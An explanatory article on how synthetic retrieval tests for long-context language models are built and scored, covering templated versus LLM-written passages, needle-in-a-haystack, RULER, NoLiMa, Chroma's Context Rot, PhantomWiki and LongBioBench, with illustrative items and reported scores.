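# Synthetic tests of retrieval in long-context language models: templated and LLM-written passages

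## The parts of a synthetic retrieval test

A synthetic retrieval test measures whether a large language model can find facts in a given text. The tester creates the text for the test, and so knows every fact in it, where each one appears, and the right answer to every question. Most of these tests use long texts, because a model that can find a sentence in one page may miss it in a few hundred.

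A model's context window is all the text it can refer to while it writes a response, including the response itself, according to *Context windows* in Anthropic's developer documentation. Developers measure the window in tokens, the units a model processes. A common word is often one token and a rare word several. Early language models handled a few dozen tokens at most. In *A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trace the later growth from 4,000 tokens to 128,000, then to 1 million and in one case 10 million.

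The context is the text in the prompt that the model may search for the answer. It must be smaller than the window, which also holds the instructions, the question and the reply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the developer page for a model released in September 2026, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens and a maximum input of 922,000.

Developers test retrieval because a model may use a long text poorly even when the text fits in its context. Anthropic warns customers that accuracy and recall fall as the token count grows. *Retrieval Quality at Context Limit* reports that earlier models often lost facts in the middle of a long context, but that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answers simple factual questions wherever the fact appears, even close to its input limit. Models still differ on harder tests such as MRCR, in which a long conversation contains eight similar requests and the model must reproduce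 the reply to one of them. According to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5% on conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 73.8% on conversations up to twice as long. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and 96.3% on the same two ranges.

### From a record to a context

Building a test item takes five steps: draw a record of facts, turn it into text, place the text among other text, write a query, and score the answer. One example is LongBioBench, a set of tests made of invented biographies, which Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models*.

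LongBioBench's code first builds a record for each person by drawing a full name, a birthdate, a birthplace, a hobby, a university, a major and a working city. The code can form a million full names from 100 first, 100 middle and 100 last names, and it makes sure that no two people share one. The universities and cities are real, but Yang and colleagues invent each person and the pairing of that person with those values.

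Here is a smaller record, made up for illustration. The person is Henrike Doval. Her birthplace is Leeds, her occupation is bookbinder, her work city is Porto and her hobby is night fishing.

The second step turns the record into a passage, one continuous piece of text about one or more people or things. A template is a sentence pattern with gaps, and code that fills the gaps yields a templated passage:

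> The birthplace of Henrike Doval is Leeds. The occupation of Henrike Doval is bookbinder. The work city of Henrike Doval is Porto. The hobby of Henrike Doval is night fishing.

Alternatively, the designer hands the record to a language model and asks for a paragraph that includes all four facts. The result, an LLM-written passage, might look like this (also made up for illustration):

> Most mornings Henrike Doval is the first to unlock the workshop in Porto where she works as a bookbinder. She learned the craft during two years in Ghent. She was born in Leeds and still has the accent. After work she fishes in the river, and on clear nights she stays until well past midnight.

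Both passages come from the same record, but a good deal differs between them.

| | Templated passage | LLM-written passage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 30 words | 61 words |
| Word choice for the hobby | "night fishing" | a rod, a river, fishing past midnight |
| Name and pronouns | full name in all four sentences | full name once, then "she" |
| Order of the facts | birthplace, occupation, work city, hobby | work city, occupation, birthplace, hobby |
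| Added detail | none | Ghent, the accent, the daily routine |
| Query words found in the hobby sentence | six of seven | one of seven ("the") |

The last row refers to the query "What is the hobby of Henrike Doval?"

If a model answers correctly from the first passage and wrongly from the second, any row of the table could be the reason, or several together. Each row is a confound for the others because they all change at once, so nobody can attribute the result to any one of them. The addition of Ghent is particularly awkward because it is not in the record, yet a careless reader could give it as the answer to a question about where Doval works.

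A designer who tries to change only the wording can still introduce confounds. Yang and colleagues have a version of their biographies with more varied sentence patterns. Biographies average about 105 tokens in the plain version and 125 in the varied one, so a context of 128,000 tokens holds some 1,249 and 1,061 people respectively. A model reading the varied version therefore has less familiar wording to deal with, but also 15% fewer people to confuse with the right one.

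Some designers split the work between code and a language model. In *RECON* (Moharir, Arya and Kembhavi, 2026), a test built from fictional criminal, medical and financial case files, code fixes every fact and derives every answer. The language model only writes the wording, which software then compares with the recorded facts.

The third step is to place the passage in the context. The needle is the text that states the fact asked for, here the sentence or two about fishing, and the haystack is the rest of the context. Yang and colleagues join biographies end to end until the text is close to the length they want, then insert the biography they will ask about at a chosen depth. In needle-in-a-haystack and parts of RULER, two older and widely used tests, the haystack is unrelated to the needle.

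A distractor is text in the haystack that resembles the needle closely enough for a model to confuse the two. "The hobby of Henrik Duval is chess" would be a strong distractor. Xia (2026), in *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, uses four distractor settings: none, low similarity, high similarity, and conflict with the needle. Xia also numbers the passages neutrally and omits the needle and distractor labels from the prompt, so a model can judge a passage's relevance only from its content.

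Because code assembles the context, the designer can change one thing and leave the rest alone. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes a generator that draws a needle from a prepared set and, for every trial, builds a new haystack around it from a large pool of distractor facts. The designer can then lengthen the haystack without changing the difficulty of the question, and the exact position of the evidence is still recorded. With existing documents, using a longer text usually means using a different text with different questions.

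### The query and the score

A designer can also write the query with a template, such as "What is the hobby of [name]?" Literal overlap is the set of words that the query and the needle share. In the templated passage about Doval, the overlap is nearly total, so a model could find the needle by matching the string "hobby of Henrike Doval" without understanding it. The LLM-written passage contains no such string, so the model has to connect "she" with a name two sentences back and recognise that fishing by night after work is a hobby.

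Testers score the model's answer by comparing it with a reference answer from the record. Exact match counts an answer as right only if it equals the reference. A strict comparison rejects "Night fishing." if the reference is "night fishing", so testers often normalise both strings first. Xia reports both strict scores and relaxed scores that ignore case, accents and punctuation. The prompt can also make a match more likely. Yang and colleagues, who use exact match for most tasks, instruct the model to output only the answer. For simple retrieval, they also supply the opening words of the reply for the model to complete.

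Token F1 gives partial credit. The tokens here are usually whole words, unlike the tokens that measure a context window. Precision *P* is the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, recall *R* is the share of the reference's words that occur in the answer, and F1 is their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If the reference is "night fishing" and the answer is "fishing at night", two of the answer's three words match, so *P* = 2/3. Both reference words are present, so *R* = 1, and F1 = 0.8. The same arithmetic for some other answers, ignoring case and punctuation, gives:

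| Answer | Exact match | Token F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Night fishing. | 1 | 1.00 |
| fishing at night | 0 | 0.80 |
| fishing | 0 | 0.67 |
| night cycling | 0 | 0.50 |
| angling after dark | 0 | 0.00 |

Both rules can misjudge answers that are worded freely. Exact match rejects the second answer, although it is correct. Token F1 gives half a point to "night cycling", which is wrong, and nothing to "angling after dark", which is right. This is a practical reason to ask for cities, dates and names, which leave little room for rephrasing. When answers have to be longer, a tester can have another language model judge them. Moharir and colleagues do this for their free-form questions and average the verdicts of two judges from different companies. Yang and colleagues avoid model judges because they may give different verdicts on the same answer.

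### Why designers invent the facts

A model asked where Marie Curie was born can answer "Warsaw" without using the context. It can draw on its parametric knowledge, the information it learned in training and stores in its parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. If a test uses real facts, a right answer may come from this knowledge, and the score then overstates how well the model retrieves.

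*SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) measured how much real names can help models answer without the documents. It took 161,000 connected facts from Wikidata, a public database, and produced two sets of documents with the same sentences and structure. One set uses the real names. In the other, Geoffrey Hinton becomes Caleb Ardent, Toronto becomes Metrovale, and the University of Toronto becomes the University of Metrovale. The test questions require combining two or more facts. Without any documents, models reached a token F1 of about 20 out of 100 on the real-name questions and close to 0 on the renamed ones.

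Results from Gu and colleagues suggest that invented names don't make a text harder for models to read, and so don't explain low scores, at least when the needed documents are in the prompt. Given those documents along with distractors, ten in all, models did at least as well on the renamed version as on the original. The proposed explanation is that knowledge of the real entities can interfere with reading the text. However, when a separate search system had to fetch the documents first, it found fewer of the right ones in the renamed set.

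A test can also add invented facts to real text instead of inventing a whole world. *Not All Needles Are Found* (2026) describes a test that uses Balzac's novels as the haystack and inserts new facts about his characters. These facts can't have been in the model's training data, although the characters may well have been.

The second reason for invention is contamination, the leak of test items, or of information about them, into a model's training data. Unlike ordinary world knowledge, contamination involves exposure to the test itself. *FictionalQA* (2025) reviews evidence that fairly small amounts can inflate scores, even when the leaked items are rephrased. The problem gets worse as a test ages. MuSiQue, a question set from 2021, was meant to be unanswerable without its reference texts, but Gu and colleagues cite a result in which the model Llama-3.3-70B scored over 26% F1 without them.

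Once an invented test's files are public, details such as Henrike Doval's hobby may enter the next model's training data and become parametric knowledge. LongBioBench can avoid this by generating new biographies for each evaluation, so that models have no fixed answers to memorise. Models can still practise the format, however. *LongZero* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes long documents about fictional entities, with questions, and then trains on them. A model trained this way might do better on a similar test than on real documents of the same length.

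### Asking with no context

Asking the same questions without the context shows whether parametric knowledge is contributing to the score. On invented facts, the score should fall to the level of guessing, which depends on how many answers are plausible. A random guess is right about once in 300 tries for LongBioBench's 300 working cities, if each city is equally likely to be the answer, and half the time for a yes-or-no question.

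Xia ran the check on both invented and real material, with three open models of 12 to 14 billion parameters. Without evidence, their answer F1 was between 0.000 and 0.008 on the invented facts and between 0.241 and 0.301 on questions from HotpotQA, which is based on Wikipedia. *MGAL* (2026), which describes a test on real documents in several languages, reports an average accuracy of 0.73 with the document and 0.31 without it. Without the document, models could answer some questions from general knowledge, such as the target year of 2030 for malaria goals, but they failed on details particular to the text.

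Models usually can't answer questions about well-made invented material without seeing it. Yang and colleagues put their plain questions to two small models without the biographies, and both failed. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) cites a similar result for CL-Bench, where GPT-5.1 solved under 1% of the tasks without the context. Human experts created CL-Bench's material by writing new content, such as the laws of fictional countries, and altering existing facts.

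Invented names and dates do not by themselves make a question unguessable. The cases in *RECON* are fictional, yet when three models attempted all 1,604 questions without the case files, at least two of the three were right on 190 of them, or 11.8%. Luck explains some of these, since at least two of three random guessers will be right about 7% of the time on a question with six options and one right answer, or on roughly 30 of the 392 such questions. The others probably owe more to the right answer being plausible. For example, a model can guess without a case file that investigators collected a sample before the laboratory reported on it. Moharir and colleagues dropped all 190 questions from their main evaluation. Asking the questions without the passages is therefore a worthwhile check even when the material is fictional.

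The check cannot detect prior knowledge of the haystack itself. Yang and colleagues point out that a model that has memorised part of the haystack may find an inserted needle more easily. If the haystack is a set of well-known essays, the one unfamiliar sentence could stand out, but the model would still fail the question with the context removed.

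## Needles inserted into unrelated text: needle-in-a-haystack and RULER

The easiest haystack to build is existing text unrelated to the needle. *Needle In A Haystack* (Kamradt, 2023) uses essays by Paul Graham, a programmer and investor. The needle is a sentence claiming that the best thing to do in San Francisco is to "eat a sandwich and sit in Dolores Park" when it's sunny. Kamradt's code inserts this sentence among the essays, asks the model about it and, by default, has another language model grade the reply.

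Kamradt varied the length of the context and the depth of the needle, measured as a percentage of the way through the text. Testing every combination of the two produces a grid of scores, which shows whether a model misses the needle only in long contexts, or only in the middle of them. Kamradt ran the test on GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 in November 2023, and developers such as Google and Anthropic soon used it on their own models.

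An English sentence has drawbacks as a needle. Kamradt's is missing a "to" before "eat", which a model may add when repeating it. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (2025) describes a scale that gives the exact sentence a 5 and the grammatically corrected version a 4. The needle has also been public since 2023, so newer models may have learned it in training. A random value avoids both problems. In *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026), the needle contains a passphrase of five random characters, generated anew for each prompt, so a model cannot have learned it in training.

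### RULER's retrieval tasks

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a set of 13 tasks from Nvidia, replaced the sandwich sentence with a template: "One of the special magic numbers for [word] is: [number]." The word is the key and the number is the value. *RULER* uses this template because code can produce as many such sentences as a task needs.

Each prompt opens with a warning that the text contains magic numbers and that a question about them will follow. The query comes at the end. In the examples below, the keys and values are made up and the dots stand for essay text.

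The single-needle variant is Kamradt's test with a different needle:

> … One of the special magic numbers for gravel is: 4081736. … What is the special magic number for gravel mentioned in the provided text?

The multi-key variant adds distractors, which have the same form but other keys:

> … One of the special magic numbers for teapot is: 7719052. … One of the special magic numbers for gravel is: 4081736. … One of the special magic numbers for lantern is: 2630948. … One of the special magic numbers for orchard is: 9154427. … What is the special magic number for gravel mentioned in the provided text?

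In the multi-value variant, several needles share one key and the model must return every value:

> … One of the special magic numbers for gravel is: 4081736. … One of the special magic numbers for gravel is: 5520913. … One of the special magic numbers for gravel is: 8367204. … One of the special magic numbers for gravel is: 1945580. … What are all the special magic numbers for gravel mentioned in the provided text?

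The multi-query variant uses different keys and asks about all of them together, in one prompt:

> … One of the special magic numbers for teapot is: 7719052. … One of the special magic numbers for gravel is: 4081736. … One of the special magic numbers for lantern is: 2630948. … One of the special magic numbers for orchard is: 9154427. … What are all the special magic numbers for teapot, gravel, lantern, and orchard mentioned in the provided text?

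Hsieh and colleagues make eight tasks from these four variants by also changing the filler and the type of key or value. One type is the UUID, a random identifier of 32 digits.

| Variant | Haystack | Key | Value | Values to return |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single | repeated stock sentences | word | number | 1 |
| Single | essays | word | number | 1 |
| Single | essays | word | UUID | 1 |
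| Multi-key | essays and three distractors | word | number | 1 |
| Multi-key | distractors only | word | number | 1 |
| Multi-key | distractors only | UUID | UUID | 1 |
| Multi-value | essays | word | number | 4 |
| Multi-query | essays | word | number | 4 |

The stock sentences begin "The grass is green. The sky is blue." and repeat until the context is long enough. RULER's scorer checks whether the expected value appears in the output. If there are four values, a model that returns only some of them gets partial credit.

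The other five tasks require more than looking up a key. In variable tracking, the haystack contains a chain of assignments such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2, and the model must list all five variables that hold the number. In two aggregation tasks, the model reads a long sequence of words and must identify the most frequent ones. In one, ten words appear 30 times each and every other word appears three times. The last two tasks use questions from SQuAD and HotpotQA, existing question sets based on Wikipedia, and place the paragraphs containing the answer among others from the same set. Since these questions concern real facts, a model may answer some from what it learned in training.

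### What the design holds constant

Hsieh and colleagues test each model at six context lengths, doubling from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens, with 500 new prompts per task and length, or 39,000 prompts per model. In the essay tasks, only the amount of filler changes with length, while the form of the needle, the wording of the query and the number of distractors stay the same. The values are random, so a model can't have learned them in training and is very unlikely to produce them by chance.

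In tasks where the haystack is made of distractors, a longer context also contains more distractors. If each takes about 25 tokens, there are about 160 in a 4,000-token context and about 5,000 in a 128,000-token context. A falling score could therefore reflect either the longer text or the larger number of wrong answers.

Models split text into tokens differently, so 128,000 tokens may be more text for one model than for another. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* measures haystack length in characters, from 10,000 to 1 million, so that every model reads the same amount of text.

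RULER gives one score for each length and doesn't report results by needle position, so unlike Kamradt's grid, it can't show whether a model misses needles in the middle. Hsieh and colleagues list this as a limitation and add that they did only preliminary checks of whether the wording of the prompt affects scores. They also chose tasks on which most models do reasonably well at 4,000 tokens, so that they could see how far scores fall at longer lengths. High scores at 4,000 tokens therefore partly reflect the choice of tasks.

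### Scores in 2024 and since

Hsieh and colleagues tested 17 models in 2024. Twelve had an advertised context window of at least 64,000 tokens, and at that length all twelve scored above 99% at finding a single needle in essays. Their averages over all 13 RULER tasks at the same length ranged from 68.1% to 95.9%, so RULER revealed differences between models that Kamradt's design did not.

The table gives some of the scores, in percent. GLM4 and LWM are open models that advertise windows of 1 million tokens.

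| Model | Single needle in essays, 128K | Eight retrieval tasks, 128K | All 13 tasks, 4K | All 13 tasks, 128K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100.0 | 99.6 | 96.7 | 94.4 |
| GPT-4 | 100.0 | 84.8 | 96.6 | 81.2 |
| GLM4 (9B) | 100.0 | 94.4 | 94.7 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 99.6 | 78.9 | 96.5 | 66.6 |
| LWM (7B) | 100.0 | 83.4 | 82.3 | 65.0 |

Hsieh and colleagues also gave each model an "effective length", the longest at which its average over the 13 tasks stays above 85.6%. Llama 3.1 70B has a claimed context length of 128,000 tokens but an effective length of 64,000. The threshold is somewhat arbitrary because it is the score of an older model, Llama 2 7B, at 4,000 tokens. LWM scores below it at every length tested, although its average fell by only 17 points between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, compared with 30 for Llama 3.1 70B.

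Yi-34B's errors are more informative than the averages. With a haystack made only of distractors, its score at 256,000 tokens was about 40 points lower. It often returned a value from a sentence close to the right one, so it had found roughly the right place in the text but couldn't find the exact key. When asked for long UUIDs, it sometimes left out digits. When asked for several values of one key, it often repeated a value it had already given. Going from one query to eight in the same prompt lowered its score by about 15 points.

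In 2024, the best score on RULER was already close to the maximum. Gemini 1.5 Pro averaged 94.4% at 128,000 tokens, so a later model can beat it by at most 5.6 points at that length, and the largest context windows are now at least eight times as long. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI published scores on MRCR, the test with eight similar requests, and the model still missed a few answers in the longest range of context lengths.

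Needle tests can still distinguish between smaller models if the context is long enough. In *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) hid 16 key-value needles in old novels and asked five open models for each value. At ordinary settings, the models found 91% to 94% of the needles, averaged over lengths from 8,000 to 1 million tokens. At 1 million tokens, they found only about three quarters, even at the settings that worked well.

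### Literal overlap as a shortcut

Like the query about Henrike Doval's hobby, RULER's queries repeat words from the text that answers them. The word "gravel" is in both the query and the needle, and probably almost nowhere else in the essays, so a model can find it and copy the number that follows. Kamradt's needle has the same weakness, because a question about the best thing to do in San Francisco repeats half of the sentence that answers it.

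*NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) introduces a needle test without this shortcut. One of its needles is "Actually, Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum", and the query is "Which character has been to Helsinki?" The only word they share is "to". The model has to know that Kiasma is in Helsinki and infer that someone who lives next door has been to the city. Some queries require another step. A question about Finland, for instance, would also require knowing that Helsinki is in Finland. The haystack is text from books.

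Modarressi and colleagues tested 13 models said to support at least 128,000 tokens. The models did well in contexts of under 1,000 tokens, but at 32,000 tokens 11 of the 13 scored less than half of their short-context result. GPT-4o was one of the two exceptions, but its score still fell from 99.3% to 69.7%.

These numbers are for models from 2025 and earlier, but small open models still find the test hard. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) gives results for two of them, on NoLiMa and on a RULER question-answering task, in percent:

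| Model and test | 4K | 8K | 16K | 32K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RULER question answering | 86.4 | 82.4 | 80.8 | 77.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, RULER question answering | 85.2 | 80.0 | 77.0 | 75.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7 | 32.9 | 27.2 | 17.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6 | 19.4 | 10.3 | 4.0 |

On the RULER task, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B score within four points of each other at every length. On NoLiMa at 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B scores four times as high as Qwen3-4B.

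The main objection to NoLiMa is that it tests knowledge along with retrieval. According to Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), 72.4% of NoLiMa's needle-question pairs require outside knowledge, such as where the Kiasma museum is. A model that has never heard of the museum will fail however well it searches. Missing knowledge can't explain GPT-4o's decline, because GPT-4o answered nearly every question correctly in short contexts and so evidently had the knowledge. It could explain part of Qwen2.5-7B's low score at 4,000 tokens. However, a method that changes how the model encodes token positions raised that score from 36.7% to 56.5%. That change adds no knowledge, so about 20 points of the original shortfall must have had another cause.

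### Similarity, distractors and the order of the filler

Chroma tried to vary how closely the needle matched the query, without requiring outside knowledge. It wrote one question about writing advice, to go with Graham's essays, and one about search systems, to go with a collection of scientific papers. For each question it wrote eight needles, some close to the question's wording and some much looser. It measured closeness with embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The needles for the essays scored from 0.445 to 0.775, where 1 would be a perfect match.

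Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, with needles at 11 depths in contexts of eight lengths. Scores fell faster with length when the needle was less similar to the question. The better models could answer from these less similar needles when the context was short, so the needles were not too obscure. Needle depth made no notable difference.

In another experiment, Chroma added distractors alongside an easy needle, a college classmate's best writing tip. One distractor gives a professor's tip, another gives the classmate's worst advice, and a third gives a tip that the writer no longer believes in. One distractor lowered scores, four lowered them further, and the effect was larger in longer contexts. Some distractors lowered scores much more than others, so the number of distractors is a poor measure of a test's difficulty. Claude models tended to reply that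 they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a confident wrong answer. A simple accuracy score counts both as equal failures, though a confident wrong answer is worse for a user.

The filler may also affect the result. Karpinska, Thai and colleagues object in *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) that a needle is easier to retrieve when it has no connection to the surrounding text. That seems plausible, since a sentence about sandwiches ought to stand out in an essay about startups. Chroma's evidence is mixed. In Graham's essays, models did better with needles about search systems than with needles about writing, as the objection predicts. In the scientific papers, they did about equally well with both kinds, even though the gap in similarity to the filler was larger than in the essays. Because it tested only two topics, Chroma drew no general conclusion. LongBioBench avoids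 the mismatch by using one biography among hundreds of others as its needle.

Chroma also shuffled the sentences of the haystack, and all 18 models did better on the shuffled text. If needles stand out because they interrupt an argument, shuffling should have made them harder to find. Chroma has no explanation for the result, but it suggests that testers can't treat filler as neutral, since two haystacks with the same topic and length can produce different scores.

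Chroma also ran two experiments that weren't needle tests. In the first, models answered 306 questions about long chat histories, given either the full history (about 113,000 tokens) or only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did significantly better with the short version. In the second, models copied out a long run of one repeated word with a single different word in it, and accuracy fell as the run grew. But a longer run also requires a longer reply, so this experiment doesn't separate the effect of input length from that of output length.

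Chroma sells retrieval software, which picks out relevant text so that the model has less to read. It therefore has a commercial interest in showing that models handle long contexts badly. The main finding is still credible, because Hsieh et al. and Modarressi et al. found the same decline with other materials, and Chroma published its code. The result on shuffled text is surprising enough that an independent replication would be useful.

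### Decoding errors that look like retrieval errors

At each step, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a separate rule, the sampler, picks one. The scorer checks only the printed number, which may be wrong even if the model gave the right digit the highest probability every time, because the sampler may have picked a different token.

The temperature setting affects how often this happens. If *p*ᵢ is the probability of token *i* at temperature 1, its probability at temperature *T* is

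*p*ᵢ(*T*) = *p*ᵢ^(1/*T*) / Σⱼ *p*ⱼ^(1/*T*)

A temperature above 1 takes probability from the likely tokens and gives it to the unlikely ones. Suppose that a model must write a seven-digit magic number one digit at a time. At each step it gives the right digit a probability of 0.97 and splits the other 0.03 evenly among the nine wrong digits. At temperature 1.5 the probability of the right digit drops to 0.83. The chance of getting all seven digits right then depends heavily on the sampler:

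| Sampler | Temperature 1 | Temperature 1.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always take the most likely digit | 100% | 100% |
| Top-p 0.9: draw from the fewest digits that together have 90% of the probability | 100% | 54% |
| Pure sampling: draw from all digits | 81% | 27% |

In this example, the model has found the needle in every case. At temperature 1, top-p keeps only the right digit, which has more than 90% of the probability. At temperature 1.5, it also keeps four wrong digits to reach 90%.

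Roush and colleagues found this pattern in real models. At temperature 1, the samplers retrieved about the same share of needles at every length. At temperature 1.5 and a context of 1 million tokens, three samplers that exclude unlikely tokens retrieved 73% to 78%, compared with 59% for top-p and 48% for pure sampling. The gap was smaller in shorter contexts. A tester who used top-p at this temperature would see a steep decline with length and might attribute all of it to retrieval.

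The proposed explanation is that models become less certain of the answer as the context grows. Roush and colleagues measured this uncertainty as entropy, which is zero when one token has all the probability. For the first token of the answer, entropy rose from 0.02 at 8,000 tokens to 0.37 at 1 million. The decoding error is therefore still partly a retrieval error, since a sampler cannot pick a wrong token when the model gives the right one all the probability. The effect also seems specific to short, exact answers. When they had models continue novels from various depths, the gap in quality between samplers did not grow with the length of the preceding text.

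Sampling can't account for most of the declines described above. Hsieh and colleagues always took the most likely token, and Chroma set the temperature to 0 wherever the model allowed it. Even the samplers that did well missed about a quarter of the needles at 1 million tokens. A tester can check for sampling errors with little extra compute by rerunning the failed prompts and taking the most likely token each time. If the right number appears, the model had found the needle. Some commercial models don't permit this, so their sampling errors are hard to separate from failures to find the needle.

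### The answer prefix

RULER's prompts end with the opening words of the answer, for example "The special magic number for gravel mentioned in the provided text is". Hsieh and colleagues added this prefix because some models would otherwise refuse to answer or start explaining. For most open chat models, they placed it at the start of the model's reply, so the model only had to supply the number. For GPT-4, they placed it at the end of the user's message, after an instruction to answer without explanation. *KV Cache Transform Coding for Compact Storage in LLM Inference* (2025) also puts the prefix in the user's message when prompting Llama models. Two published scores for the same RULER task may therefore come from different prompts.

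The difference is larger with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A prefix at the start of the reply would make them skip those steps, so testers drop it. The model then has no prefix to guide its answer, which may lower its score, but it can go over the text again in its reasoning, which may raise it. If it scores higher than an older model that received the prefix, the improvement could come from better retrieval or from the extra reasoning.

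Output limits and the scoring rule also matter more for reasoning models. The KV cache experiments stop each reply after 128 tokens, which is enough for a number but could cut off a reasoning model before it gives one. RULER's scorer checks whether the right value appears anywhere in the output, so a model that lists all four magic numbers in its reasoning and then chooses the wrong one could still get full marks. A fair comparison would omit the prefix for every model, leave enough room for reasoning, and score only the final answer.

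## Passages built from templates

In RULER's essay tasks, only the needle comes from a template. The essays around it contain thousands of facts that nobody has listed, so the test's designer can't say exactly what else might pass for an answer. When the whole context comes from templates, the designer has a complete list of the facts in it.

The answer key comes from that list and is correct unless the code has a bug. The designer also decides how many times the context states each fact. The templated passage about Henrike Doval mentions her hobby exactly once, whereas an essay may make the same point twice in different words, which gives a model two chances to find it. A tester can move Doval's passage from the start of the context to the middle, or replace "night fishing" with "chess", without changing any other sentence. If the score then changes over enough prompts to rule out chance,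 the edit caused the change.

### PhantomWiki: an invented community

Gong, Stankevičiūtė and colleagues (2025), in *PhantomWiki*, describe a program that generates a fictional community and writes an encyclopedia-style article about everyone in it. The program first builds family trees by repeatedly picking a person and adding a parent or a child, within limits such as a maximum number of children, until the community reaches the requested size. It then makes each pair friends with a fixed probability. A community of 50 has 1,225 pairs and therefore 2^1225 possible sets of friendships, so a model trained on one community has learned next to nothing about another. The program also gives everyone a date of birth that fits the family tree, one of more than 300 jobs and one of more than 600 hobbies.

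Templates turn these facts into articles of about 160 tokens, with sentences such as "The hobby of David is birdwatching." An article states a person's job once, but family ties appear several times. In one sample, the article on Stacia Toombs lists Shelli Beltran as her sibling and again as her sister, and the article on Shelli Beltran does the same for Stacia Toombs, so the context states this relationship four times. A model that overlooks one statement may still find another, which probably makes a person's sister easier to look up than a person's job.

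The questions come from a grammar, a set of rules for building sentences out of parts. A simplified version has three rules:

```
question  →  Who is R ?
R         →  the [relation] of R'
R'        →  R, or a [name]
```

Using the second rule once gives "Who is the friend of David?" Using it three times gives "Who is the nephew of the friend of the brother of David?" The full grammar also covers attributes ("Who is the person whose hobby is birdwatching?") and counting ("How many brothers does David have?"). In their experiments, Gong and colleagues filled in 50 templates from the grammar ten times each, which gave 500 questions per community.

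To compute the answers, they store the community's facts in Prolog, a programming language for logic, together with rules such as this one:

```
nephew(X, Y) :- sibling(X, A), son(A, Y).
```

Y is a nephew of X if X has a sibling A and A has a son Y. The model under test is given only the articles, which mention only close relatives, so finding a nephew takes two steps and finding a second cousin takes five. For each question, the grammar also produces the matching Prolog query, and Prolog returns every person who satisfies it. A question about the nephews of someone's friends may have a dozen right answers, and a human question-writer could easily miss some.

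A model replies with a list of names, which is scored by F1 over whole names instead of words. If there are three nephews and the model lists two of them plus one wrong name, precision, recall and F1 are all 2/3. The table gives average F1 scores, in percent, when the prompt contains all the articles. "Step by step" means the prompt included ten worked examples of reasoning towards an answer.

| Model | Direct, 50 people | Direct, 500 people | Step by step, 50 people | Step by step, 500 people |
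| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 42.4 | 18.3 | 52.4 | 19.7 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2 | 16.8 | 50.7 | 41.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 28.5 | 17.4 | 34.6 | 25.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 25.6 | 11.6 | 48.4 | 26.0 |

The low scores at 50 people come mostly from errors in reasoning. With so few articles, models answered the easiest questions almost perfectly, and their scores fell as questions required more steps. Gong and colleagues attribute the further decline at 500 people to retrieval, because the question templates stay the same as the community grows.

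Community size also changes the questions slightly. There are about 300 possible jobs, so a question about "the person whose occupation is actuary" fits 1.2 people on average in a community of 50 and 2.7 in a community of 500, and the model has to name them all. Another experiment suggests that this matters less than the amount of text. Instead of getting every article in the prompt, the models searched for articles and opened them one at a time. Llama 3.3 70B then scored 35.8% at 50 people and 35.6% at 500, and GPT-4o scored 38.7% and 37.4%. If the questions had become much harder, these scores should have fallen too, although a search tool makes it easy to find everyone with a given job.

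The exact context lengths are unclear. Articles of 160 tokens would add up to 8,000 tokens for 50 people and 80,000 for 500, but Gong and colleagues report about 16,000 for the smaller context.

PhantomWiki builds its articles from templates because, in trials, Llama 3.3 70B introduced factual errors, and catching them would have required extra spending and outside supervision. An article with an error may contradict the answer key, so a model that reads it correctly is marked wrong. Newer models presumably make fewer mistakes, but if only 1% of articles had one, a community of 500 people would still have five faulty articles, and a question that involves several people could depend on any of them. With templates, PhantomWiki's code also writes a million articles in about 12 minutes on eight ordinary processor cores.

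### LongBioBench: one biography, several versions

Most PhantomWiki questions require reasoning as well as retrieval. LongBioBench, the set of invented biographies introduced earlier, starts with plain retrieval and then adds difficulties. In the standard version, each biography has six sentences, one for each attribute, always in the same order, and every sentence uses the person's full name.

A context of 128,000 tokens holds about 1,250 of these biographies, each with a sentence that begins "The hobby of". In RULER's essays, a model can find the needle by looking for the word "gravel", but here it has to use the name because every biography contains the word "hobby". The code draws on only 100 first names, so about 12 people in the context share each one, and a model must match at least two parts of a name to be fairly sure that it has the right person.

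Yang and colleagues then change how the biographies state the facts:

| Version | Sample sentence | Tokens per biography | Biographies in 128,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | The hobby of [name] is dandyism. | 106 | 1,249 |
| Paraphrase | [name] worked in Dhaka. | 124 | 1,061 |
| Pronoun | I was born on 1993-06-26. | 103 | 1,277 |

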